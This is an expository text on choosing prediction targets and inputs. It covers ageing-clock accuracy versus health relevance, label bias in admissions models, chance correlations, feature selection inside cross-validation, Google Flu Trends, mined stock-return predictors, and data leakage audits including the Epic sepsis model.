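A target can be recorded accurately and still be the wrong quantity. Ageing clocks are models that estimate age from biological measurements, often from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that changes over a lifetime. The developers of the first clocks trained them on calendar age, which they knew exactly. But they were interested in biological age, roughly how far a person's body has aged, and they used the gap between predicted and calendar age as a sign of it. On this view, a 60-year-old with a predicted age of 66 is ageing fast.

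An aging clock that fitted calendar age perfectly would predict 60 for every 60-year-old, healthy or dying, so the gap between predicted and calendar age would always be zero. Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025) call this the biomarker paradox in *Do we actually need aging clocks?*. Such a clock would help a forensic scientist estimate an unknown person's age, but it would be useless for assessing health.

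The problem begins well before the fit is perfect. Suppose one methylation site tracks calendar age with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 years. A second site tracks biological age exactly, and the difference between biological and calendar age has a standard deviation of 6 years. In a sample with a wide range of ages, the clock that best predicts calendar age gives the first site a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1. Its typical error is 1.9 years, compared with 6 for the second site alone. But the correlation between the age gap (predicted minus calendar age) and how fast the person has aged is 0.32, compared with 1 for the second site alone.

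Zhang, Vallerga and colleagues (2019), in *Improved precision of epigenetic clock estimates across tissues*, looked for this effect in 13,661 blood and saliva samples. They estimated that methylation can account for nearly all the variation in calendar age, so a near-perfect clock is possible in principle. Their best clock had a typical error of about 2 years. They then tested clocks on two groups of older people in Scotland, 1,342 in total, of whom 600 had died. As the training samples grew from 335 people to 12,710, the clocks became more accurate, but the statistical evidence linking the age gap to death weakened. With two well-known early clocks, named after Hannum and Horvath, each extra five years of age gap was associated with a 9% to 19% higher death rate. With the best new clock, the increase was 8% in one group and zero in the other, and neither figure was statistically significant.

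This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues also used a second training method, and its clocks gave increases of 20% and 25%. These were larger than the early clocks' increases, but also not significant. An accurate clock puts few people five years away from their real age, so its estimates of these increases are imprecise. Part of the early clocks' link with death also seems to come from the mix of white blood cells in a sample, which affects methylation and varies with health. After adjustment for cell counts, none of the links passed a significance test that allowed for the number of comparisons. A biologist studying how DNA ages would want that adjustment, but someone who only wants to forecast deaths might not.

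Brain-age models, which predict calendar age from a brain scan, show a similar pattern. Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, analysed scans from 46,381 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. A linear regression predicted age less accurately than two neural networks, but its age gaps (predicted age minus calendar age) differed more between patients and matched controls. The models' inputs also differed, because the regression used ready-made brain measurements and the networks used the scans themselves. In a second experiment, they changed only the strength of the penalty on the regression's coefficients. Raising the penalty above the level that best predicted age made the predictions less accurate but, up to a point, increased the difference between patients and controls. The model relied less on details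 of particular regions and more on total grey matter volume, which many brain disorders affect.

The best inputs for calendar age may therefore not be the best ones for disease. *Aging as an active player in Alzheimer’s Disease Classification* (2025) compares the two. Brain-scan measurements predicted age better, while cognitive tests were more sensitive to differences between clinical groups, though the results varied with the model and how the researchers split the data. A modeller who chose inputs by their fit to age might discard the cognitive tests.

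A clock can misestimate calendar age because it responds to illness or because it is noisy. Only the first kind of error helps measure health, so a less accurate clock is not necessarily a better measure of it. In *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies* (2023), Jirsaraie and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and usefulness across the models from ten studies, although one of the ten did show a significant inverse relation. *Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults* (2025) compares methylation clocks whose correlations with calendar age range from 0.60 to 0.90. Five of the clocks predicted death, and neither the most accurate nor the least accurate was among them.

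An accurate clock is also poor evidence that its inputs play a part in ageing. In *Enhancing the performance and interpretability of epigenetic clocks*, Patel, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) trained 100 clocks using only sites that were weakly related to age and lay outside the regions where gene-regulating proteins are known to bind. Their median error was 3.77 years, compared with 5.95 years for Horvath's original clock on the same people. A model that combines thousands of weak inputs can predict age well even if none of them matters much individually.

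Changing the target seems to matter more than changing the accuracy. Patel and colleagues tested several clocks on 18,858 people in Scotland, of whom 1,517 had died. They compared the clocks by hazard ratio, the factor by which the death rate rises when the age gap increases by one standard deviation. Their own clock predicted calendar age most accurately of those tested and had a hazard ratio of 1.07. Horvath's later clock was less accurate and had a ratio of 1.05. GrimAge2, whose developers trained it to predict mortality, had a ratio of 1.59.

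Mavrommatis, Belsky and colleagues (2025), in *An unbiased comparison of 14 epigenetic clocks*, extended the comparison to 174 diseases over ten years, using almost the same group of people. After adjusting for smoking, weight, alcohol, education and deprivation, they found 176 significant links between a clock and a disease, only nine of which came from the seven clocks trained on calendar age. These seven still carried some information about health, since each had between 12 and 29 significant links before the adjustment for lifestyle, and four of them predicted death. Even the best clock, GrimAge2, added little to what a doctor could learn by asking questions. Including it with the other factors raised the AUC for death within ten years from 0.851 to 0.865.

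Kriukov and colleagues ask why anyone should estimate biological age when a model could predict disease or death directly. One answer is that researchers know everyone's calendar age, while deaths and diagnoses take years to accumulate, so training on age might be a useful first step. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests this with brain-age models trained on 53,542 people and then used to predict outcomes related to Alzheimer's disease in 1,848 people. The gap between predicted age and calendar age, used alone, predicted these outcomes poorly. The brain-age models matched models trained directly on the outcomes only after the researchers retrained the brain-age models for the new task and replaced the gap with the larger set of numbers these models compute internally.

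Some age gaps do perform well. *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (2025) describes a clock built from seven clinical measurements without training on deaths. It separated longer-lived from shorter-lived men about as well as PhenoAge, a clock trained using mortality data, though PhenoAge did better among women. In *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025), a brain-age gap calculated from proteins predicted Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.844, compared with 0.829 for a model that included PhenoAge and cognitive function. Clinical measurements and proteins may respond so strongly to disease that a model trained on them to predict age almost inevitably picks up information about health too. Whether it has done so can only be determined by testing the age gap against health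 outcomes, because a good fit to calendar age does not show it.

### Choosing inputs by their meaning

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that some inputs should be removed, but not how to find them when a model has hundreds of inputs and the quantity wanted isn't recorded. This is the usual situation when the target is a human judgement, as in hiring, university admissions or the training of reward models for AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose using only the criteria that experts consider relevant.

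They tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created a biased target by raising each man's score and lowering each woman's by random amounts that averaged b points. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, trained models on the biased scores, and checked whom each model would admit if the programme took the top 20%.

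The standard method converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. Isley and colleagues left gender out of the inputs, but the embeddings of essays, letters and CVs still allowed a model to identify it with an AUC of 0.996. To measure bias, they swapped names, pronouns and other signs of gender in each application and recorded how much the predicted score changed. In their setup, the average advantage of appearing male should be

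−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

where −0.67 is the model's bias when b is zero, a slight advantage for women, and 0.912 is how far the swap raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. The measured values matched this closely. At b = 2.5 the advantage is about 3.9 points, and the model admitted almost no women.

The researchers removed signs of gender from the documents before computing the embeddings, but a model could still identify gender with an AUC of 0.812. They also tried averaging each applicant's predictions as a man and as a woman, which removed both the measured bias and women's slight initial advantage. That advantage seems to have come from gaps in what the embeddings captured rather than from unfair scoring, so the correction penalised women and produced a weaker class.

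For their own method, the researchers worked with admissions staff to list 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, the strength of each recommendation and the clarity of the essays. They had a language model score every application on each measure, then trained the prediction model on these "rubric embeddings" alone. Swapping the signs of gender now made almost no difference. At every level of injected bias, this model admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. A model given both kinds of embedding predicted the biased scores more accurately and the original scores less accurately, as the exclusion theorem would suggest. Choosing between these two models by their fit to the recorded target would therefore have favored the one that was worse at predicting the original scores.

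A rubric does not remove every kind of label bias, because the model still learns its weights from the biased target. In an example from Isley and colleagues, if women do more public service and the recorded scores are unfair to women, the model may give public service too little weight. A rubric also takes a lot of expert time. Leaving out group membership can do harm in medicine, where it sometimes helps predict risk.

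The test also favoured the rubric in two ways. First, the injected bias depended only on gender, whereas real prejudice might affect some women more than others or work through criteria that look legitimate. Second, the test treated the officers' scores as the truth, and the rubric came from the same admissions office, so it probably contained most of what the officers had considered. If the officers' scores already undervalued some applicants, a model could reproduce the mistake exactly and still appear perfect. Checking for that would require a separate measure of quality, such as students' later performance, which the programme can observe only for those it admits.

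## Screening many candidate inputs without selecting noise

A modeller who has the right target can still choose the wrong inputs, because in a long list of candidates some will match the target by luck. Suppose an analyst has 200 statistics on each of the 32 National Football League teams, and all of the statistics are unrelated to winning. The strongest correlation between any of them and the teams' results will typically be about 0.50, positive or negative. If the analyst had picked one statistic in advance, a correlation that strong would occur by luck only about once in 280 tries.

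### How strong chance correlations get

If an input is unrelated to the target, its correlation over n independent cases is roughly normal around zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that it lands further than t from zero, in either direction, is then at most about exp(−nt²/2). Among m unrelated inputs, the expected number beyond t is at most m times that. Setting this to 1 and solving for t gives a rough ceiling for the largest chance correlation:

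t = √(2 ln(m) / n)

For 200 statistics and 32 teams, the ceiling is 0.58, which is slightly high. If the statistics are also unrelated to each other, an exact calculation gives an 11% chance that any of their correlations with the outcome exceeds 0.58, and a median of 0.50 for the largest.

| Unrelated inputs | 32 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
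| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Collecting more cases helps more than dropping candidate inputs. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the ceiling, as does cutting the inputs from 10,000 to ten. But n must count only independent cases, and there may be far fewer of those than rows in the file. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people. If the model is meant to work on new people, the sample size is 30.

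Lucky inputs look even better when a modeller combines them and tests the combination on the same cases. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, treated one column as the outcome and regressed it on the other 50. R-squared was 0.50, which is what 50 useless inputs should give with 100 rows, and the overall test was correctly not significant (p = 0.53). Fifteen inputs were significant at the lenient 25% level and one at the usual 5% level. Freedman then regressed the outcome on just those 15 inputs, using the same rows. R-squared fell to 0.36, but the overall p-value dropped to 0.0005. Fourteen of the 15 were now significant at the 25% level and six at the 5% level.

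The second regression looks convincing because its test does not account for the first. In a screening like this, the quarter of the inputs with the luckiest coefficients accounts for about 72% of the fit, or 0.36 of the original 0.50. The test compares that 0.36 with the roughly 0.15 expected from 15 useless inputs that had not been selected. *Exploring Hoover and Perez's experimental designs* identifies this experiment as the origin of a literature on how many inputs a regression can safely include. According to *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010), such false findings are common whenever there are about as many inputs as cases.

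Selection can pick noise even when some of the candidate inputs are useful, as they usually are in real data. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, simulated variable selection with some real inputs among the candidates. In most samples, a large percentage of the selected inputs were noise. The adjusted R-squared was highly inflated, because it corrects for the number of inputs in the final model but not for the others the modeller tried.

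Freedman's second regression would have been a fair test if it had been run on 100 new rows. In *High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, Wasserman and Roeder (2009) develop a procedure based on the same idea. It fits a set of candidate models, selects one by cross-validation, and then uses significance tests to remove inputs, with separate cases for each stage. The drawback is that each stage has only part of the data.

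### Choosing inputs before or during cross-validation

Cross-validation exposes chance correlations only if the choice of inputs happens inside it. Suppose a researcher has 60 patients, randomly labels half of them "ill" and half "healthy", and has 10,000 random inputs for each. Nothing can predict these labels better than a coin. A common but mistaken workflow goes like this:

1. Rank the 10,000 inputs by how well they separate "ill" from "healthy" among all 60 patients.
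2. Keep the best 20.
3. Cross-validate a classifier that uses those 20 inputs, with the patients in ten groups of six.
4. Report the share of correct predictions.

The patients tested in step 3 had already helped to choose the inputs in step 1. An input got onto the list partly because it happened to be high for the "ill" patients in the test group, so it naturally classifies them well. The correct workflow repeats the ranking inside the loop:

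1. Set aside one group of six patients.
2. Rank all 10,000 inputs using only the other 54 patients, and keep the best 20.
3. Train the classifier on the 54 and predict the six.
4. Start again from the full list of 10,000 for each of the other nine groups, and report the share of correct predictions over all 60 patients.

Baygin and colleagues use a test of this size as a teaching example, in which the first workflow has an accuracy of 93.3% and the second 51.7%. They wrote these figures by hand instead of training a classifier, but the first is realistic. The best 20 of 10,000 random inputs would each have a correlation of about 0.4 with the labels, and adding them up with their signs aligned would classify about 98% of the 60 patients correctly.

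*Common pitfalls*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, includes a version of this example that someone actually ran. It has 200 cases with random labels and 10,000 random inputs, from which the program keeps the best 25. The model got 76% of the held-out cases right when the program chose the inputs using all the cases, and 50% when it used only the training cases. The inflation is smaller than in the example with 60 patients, as expected, because the ceiling for chance correlations falls from 0.55 to 0.30.

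The classic demonstration on real data comes from cancer research. Around 2000, researchers began measuring the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples, and several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to diagnose a cancer almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets. One covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 of them tumours. The other covered 7,129 genes in 72 patients with one of two types of leukaemia.

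The first analysis added genes one at a time to a simple linear classifier, using all the samples to choose them. With three genes, the cross-validated error was 6.5% for colon cancer and zero for leukaemia. When the selection was repeated inside each round of cross-validation, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%. The genes still carried information, since calling every colon sample a tumour would be wrong 35% of the time, but the near-perfect results arose because the samples used to test the classifier had also been used to choose its genes.

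Ambroise and McLachlan also checked the corrected error estimate against samples not used in the selection. They split the colon data in half 50 times, each time choosing genes and training another type of classifier on one half. The average error on the other half was at least 17.5%, however many genes they kept, and cross-validation that repeated the selection in each fold gave similar estimates. Wrong labels may account for some of this error, because the labels of six colon samples were in doubt.

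Choosing genes by fit barely improved the predictions. As the procedure discarded genes, the corrected error stayed about the same until about 64 genes were left, then rose sharply. A short list could still be useful, since a test of 64 genes is cheaper than a test of 2,000.

Each round of the correct workflow produces its own list of inputs, and with thousands of genes to choose from, the lists may share only a few. Cross-validation therefore tests the procedure for choosing inputs, not any particular list. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), an analysis of blood tests for Parkinson's disease, makes this explicit by selecting gene measurements afresh in each of 15 training sets and reporting how often each one was chosen.

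Some steps that don't use the labels also need to go inside the cross-validation loop. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that one such step, keeping the inputs that vary most, can bias cross-validation in either direction if the modeller does it on all the cases first.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. Its estimates were available almost at once, while the official figures, compiled by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from doctors' reports, take a week or two to appear. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They took 50 million common search queries and checked how closely each query's weekly popularity followed the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in nine regions. They ranked the queries by average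 fit, regardless of meaning, then added them together one at a time from the top of the ranking and tested each total on held-out data.

The best total used 45 queries, mostly about symptoms, remedies and complications of flu. "High school basketball" was in the top 100 but not among the 45. Ginsberg and colleagues pointed out that its season in the United States coincides with the flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The final model had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures from 2007–08 that they had not used to build it.

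The model made its first large error in the spring of 2009, when a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season and the estimates were much too low. Google revised the model that autumn. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were about double the CDC figure. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

David Lazer and colleagues gave the best-known explanation in *Science* in 2014. Google had searched 50 million queries for those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so it was bound to find some that fitted but had nothing to do with flu. On this account, the original model partly detected winter rather than flu, which is why it missed an epidemic in spring. Google's researchers instead attributed the 2009 error to people searching differently during the pandemic.

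Random coincidence cannot have been the main problem. With 50 million unrelated queries and 1,152 independent data points, the highest correlation expected by chance is only 0.18, and the model's correlation with the training data was about 0.90. But the data points were far from independent, because they came from nine regions whose flu seasons largely coincide, over about four winters. Any query that rose every winter and fell every summer would fit well. Searches for "high school basketball" really do track flu in any ordinary year, because both are seasonal. The 2007–08 test could not reveal the problem because flu peaked in winter that year too.

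Seasonal queries are a poor explanation for the later errors, because they should make a model wrong in unusual seasons, and the estimates were too high almost every week for two years. Google blamed heavy news coverage in the winter of 2012–13, which may have led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues replied that the estimates had already been too high in the previous season. They pointed instead to changes in Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses. This explanation fits the timing better, but outsiders could not test it because Google never released the full list of queries.

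The searches still contained useful information. In the comparison by Lazer and colleagues, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.486, while a simple forecast from the CDC's figures for previous weeks had an average error of 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232. Google's mistake was to rely on the searches alone when the CDC's slower but more dependable figures were freely available.

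### What the remedies guarantee and cost

Besides choosing the inputs, modellers usually decide how many to keep and how strongly to penalise the coefficients, often by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best cross-validated score. That score is too high because part of it is due to luck. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) credits Varma and Simon with confirming in 2006 that an unbiased score requires nested cross-validation. This method uses an inner round of cross-validation, on the training cases only, to make all the choices, and an outer round to test the result on cases not used to make those choices.

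The outer score is a nearly unbiased estimate of how well the whole procedure will do on new cases from the same source. It does not correct for wrong labels or an unrepresentative sample. The main drawback is computing time. With K outer groups, k inner groups and C combinations to try, the modeller must train K(kC + 1) models. Baygin and colleagues calculate this number for ten outer and five inner groups. Twenty combinations require 1,010 models, and five settings with four possible values each require 51,210. Trying 100 random combinations instead of all 1,024 reduces that to 5,010.

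A single final test on untouched cases, like the one Kaggle's organisers run, is simpler, and its score is unbiased however messy the search was. But those cases can't be used for training, and if there are few of them, the score is imprecise. With 200 test cases and a true accuracy of 86%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. The test also works only once. Suppose a modeller scores 50 versions on those 200 cases, all with a true accuracy of 86% and with independent errors. The best score will be about 91%.

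Different versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so reusing test cases to compare them often does less damage than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Roelofs and colleagues studied Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test cases used for the public ranking.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in 2015 for analysts who cannot keep collecting new cases. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The answers remain accurate even when each new model depends on earlier answers, but only until the program has detected a set number of overfitted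 models. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out cases, so the method works much better for data on a million customers than for data on 32 teams.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a procedure has found any signal. The modeller randomly reassigns the labels among the cases, reruns everything including the choice of inputs, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. If the score on the real labels beats all 100 scores on shuffled labels, the p-value is 1/101. This p-value is valid for any procedure, as long as the cases are interchangeable when there is no signal. Shuffling also exposes the mistaken workflow above, because its accuracy would be over 90% on shuffled labels too. The test requires training everything 100 more times, and it does not show which inputs are related to the outcome.

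Flu seasons show why the shuffled cases have to be interchangeable. If Google had shuffled individual weeks, "high school basketball" would have passed easily, because shuffling weeks destroys the winter peak. A better test would have paired each year's searches with another year's flu figures. Basketball searches would have fitted almost as well as before, showing that the fit came from the time of year. However, five seasons can be ordered in only 120 ways.

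Two further methods try to identify which inputs are real. Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published in 2010, repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the inputs that it picks in at least a share π of the runs. If each run picks q of the m candidates on average, the expected number of noise inputs on the final list is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) m)

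If each run picks ten of 200 statistics and the method keeps those picked in at least 90% of runs, it keeps at most about 0.6 noise inputs on average. This guarantee assumes that every noise input is equally likely to be picked and that the selection does better than guessing. The method can also miss useful inputs. If two statistics carry nearly the same information, each run may pick one or the other, so that neither reaches 90%.

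Knockoffs, introduced by Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès in 2015, limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of noise among the selected inputs. For each input, the modeller creates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no link of its own to the target. A model then receives both sets, and each input's score W is its importance minus the importance of its copy. A useless input is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many of the large positive ones are luck. The modeller picks the smallest threshold t for which

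(1 + number of inputs with W ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with W ≥ t)

is no more than the rate they will accept. If 30 inputs score above t and two score below −t, the ratio is 3/30, or 10%.

Good copies are hard to make. The original method needs at least twice as many cases as inputs, and later versions need a good model of how all the inputs vary together. The analyst with 200 statistics and 32 teams has neither enough cases nor such a model. Even under ideal conditions, with a limit of 10%, the method selects at least ten inputs or none, because the numerator can't be less than 1.

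Neither method asks why an input follows the target. Stability selection would probably have kept "high school basketball", since it followed flu every winter.

### Mined and published predictors of stock returns

Finance offers an unusually large test of whether it is safer to consider only inputs that a theory supports, because researchers have published hundreds of company characteristics that are supposed to predict which stocks will do well. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compare 173 of these predictors with ones they found by brute force.

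They mechanically combined 242 accounting variables, such as assets, debt and inventories, into 29,315 ratios. Each ratio was either one variable divided by another or the change in one variable divided by the earlier value of another. They ranked stocks by each ratio and simulated buying the tenth at one end of the ranking and betting against the tenth at the other end. Then, for each published predictor, they kept every ratio whose strategy had an average return with a t-statistic above 2 in either direction, roughly the usual 5% test, over the years the predictor's discoverers had studied. About 6,000 ratios passed each time.

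All the strategies were scaled to earn 1% a month in the original years and then followed afterwards. The published predictors kept 53% of their return on average and the mined ones 51%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. The published predictors were therefore hardly better than those found by a search that used no theory.

The result is consistent with Freedman's. If all 29,315 ratios had been useless, about 1,300 would have passed the test by luck. Since 6,000 passed, most probably had some real link to returns, at least in those years. Chen and colleagues also tried a pool with no information in it, an idea from the economist Campbell Harvey. They formed 3,160 strategies from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example buying stocks whose symbol starts with A and betting against those starting with B. The strategies that passed the same test earned about nothing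 afterwards. The pool of accounting ratios was nearly ten times as large and gave far better results, so the number of candidates matters less than how many of them have a real link to returns.

Mining also found the same ideas as the researchers, and earlier. In data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 strongest variables all belonged to themes that appear in the later literature, such as investment, share issues and growth in inventories. Many of the papers on these themes came out in the 1990s and 2000s. The returns on these 20 variables did not shrink on average from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they fell to about 40% of their original size.

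Predictors with a stronger theory behind them didn't hold up better either. Chen and colleagues read the original papers and found that 34 of the 173 predictors rested on an argument about risk, the kind of explanation economists have usually trusted most. These lost 66% of their return after the original period, compared with 43% for the rest. The gap is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that risk-based predictors do worse, but nothing in the study suggests that they do better.

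The published predictors also had to fit the data, so this comparison does not fully separate theory from fit. A researcher whose theory produced a weak result would have had trouble publishing it, and some researchers may have found the pattern first and the explanation afterwards. Chen and colleagues say that academic research is hard to distinguish from data mining in their results, and that their sample covers research published up to 2016.

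The mined returns are harder to earn than the averages suggest. In a separate test, the strategies with the lowest returns over the previous 30 years kept 83% of the magnitude of that return in the following year, which an investor could exploit by reversing the strategies. That figure gives tiny companies the same weight as large ones within each strategy. Weighting companies by market value reduced it to 43%.

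The mining relied on some knowledge, since someone had to decide that accounts were a better place to look than ticker symbols. It also used decades of returns on thousands of companies. An analyst with 32 teams can't rely as much on the data to separate good statistics from bad ones. Choosing 20 plausible statistics before looking at the results lowers the largest correlation that chance is likely to produce only from 0.58 to 0.43, but if most of the 20 are truly related to the outcome, most of those that pass the test will be too.

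## Tracing each input to find leaked information about the outcome

A leaked input passes every test for chance correlations because its link with the target is real. Stability selection would keep the antibiotics field in the pneumonia records, shuffling the labels would confirm that the field helps predict the target, and nested cross-validation would score the model highly. To find the leak, the modeller has to trace where the input's values came from.

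### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". For most inputs, legitimacy depends on whether the value would be available at the moment of prediction. The paper also recommends a "learn-predict separation", in which the modeller learns everything, including how to clean and rescale the data, from one set of cases and applies it unchanged to new ones.

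Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No held-out data | Scoring a model on the cases that trained it |
| Processing training and test cases together | Copying rare cases to balance the data, then splitting it |
| Choosing inputs on all the cases | Ranking genes with the test patients included |
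| Duplicates | The same record in both the training and the test data |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
| Test cases older than training cases | Training on 2020 and testing on 2015 |
| Related training and test cases | Tissue images from one patient in both sets |
| Unrepresentative test cases | An autism test that leaves out borderline cases |

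Kapoor and Narayanan include the last type because, like the others, it produces a score that the model will not reach on the population it is meant for. It isn't leakage in the usual sense, since leaving out borderline cases gives the model no information about the answers.

Princeton University's list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, grew from 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields in 2023 to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list is compiled from reviews published by other researchers, most of whom read only the papers and not the code, so the true number is probably higher. But the list can't show what share of all research is affected, because it covers only fields where somebody looked and found errors. The rates vary widely, from 18 of 122 papers in a review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

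Only seven of the 41 reviews on the list mention illegitimate inputs. Such inputs may be rarer than other leaks, or just harder to spot. Any reader can notice a missing test set, but recognizing that a column of drug names leaks the outcome takes some medical knowledge.

### How to audit the inputs

To audit an input, the modeller first finds the latest record that went into it and checks that this record existed when the model had to predict. Looking at the column's name is not enough. Suppose a university predicts on 1 March which students will fail, and one input is a student's logins up to that date divided by the class average. If a programmer calculated the average over the whole term, the input contains information from after 1 March.

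*When Can We Trust Early Warnings* (2026) describes a way to prevent this in predictions about students. The program deletes everything dated after the prediction time t from every source before it joins tables or calculates averages. For each group of inputs, it also stores the latest timestamp of any record it used, and it stops if that timestamp is later than t. This works only if the timestamp shows when a value became available. A laboratory may date a blood test by when the nurse took the sample, although the result appeared hours later. The protocol excludes fields whose timestamps don't show whether the value was available by t, unless the researchers state an assumption about when it became available.

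Software can also search for leaks. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes a system for detecting money laundering, uses property-based testing. In this method, a program generates many artificial cases and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, such as that payments made after time t must never change the inputs at time t. The tests found defects that had been missed in review.

Next, the modeller asks who recorded each value and what that person already knew. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a prominent study of high blood pressure used blood-pressure drugs as an input. A doctor has already diagnosed any patient who is taking these drugs, so there is nothing left to predict.

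The third check is for leaks introduced by processing. Even if every raw column is legitimate, a step that uses the outcome can leak it into one of them. The modeller should list every such step and confirm that it runs on training cases only. Examples are choosing inputs, filling in missing values from the rest of the row (outcome included), and replacing a category with its average outcome.

The modeller then tests each input alone and looks for an explanation if one predicts the target almost perfectly, or if the whole model does much better than expected. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of university dropout, the first models were implausibly perfect. The researchers traced this to two administrative fields that staff had filled in after the outcome, and removed both fields. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper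 that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Earlier studies had found this very hard, and the high accuracy turned out to be due to leakage.

Surprisingly good results were a sign of leakage in research on civil war too. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers that had shared their data and code, and found leakage in exactly the four that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the other their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

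Finally, the modeller removes suspicious inputs and retrains the model. A large drop in the score shows that the model relied on an input, but removing a genuine cause would produce the same drop. A small drop doesn't rule out a leak, because another column may contain the same information. For example, doctors who suspect an infection often order a blood culture and antibiotics together, so removing only one of these has little effect. A better test is to remove everything recorded at the same stage, or to score only the predictions made before that stage.

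### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital-records software, built a widely used model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, according to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this model's predictions from before treatment began. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

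| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. Blood cultures made the most difference of the four signs. The AUC was 0.53 for predictions made before a culture order and 0.61 for those made before an order for fluids.

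The antibiotics field in this model passes the legitimacy test if the test is read literally. In the earlier pneumonia example, the field was blank when the model had to predict. Here, the order is already in the record when the model calculates its next score, so the model can use it on live patients. But the doctor who placed the order doesn't need the warning. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the information is available to the model when it predicts and whether the person receiving the prediction already has it.

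The method of scoring probably exaggerates the fall from 0.87 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score before the cut-off, and a longer period offers more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, which raises the AUC when every prediction up to discharge counts. But patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, so an earlier cut-off leaves them with few scores, while many other patients still have days of scores. This could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model had some skill. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data on each patient. The drop therefore does not measure how much of the 0.87 came from doctors' suspicions, but it does show that the model gave little useful warning before doctors acted.

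The target may have had a similar problem. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Michigan Medicine Laboratories that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals. He also said that Epic had tied the onset of sepsis to when clinicians acted. A model trained on such a target learns partly to predict when clinicians will act.

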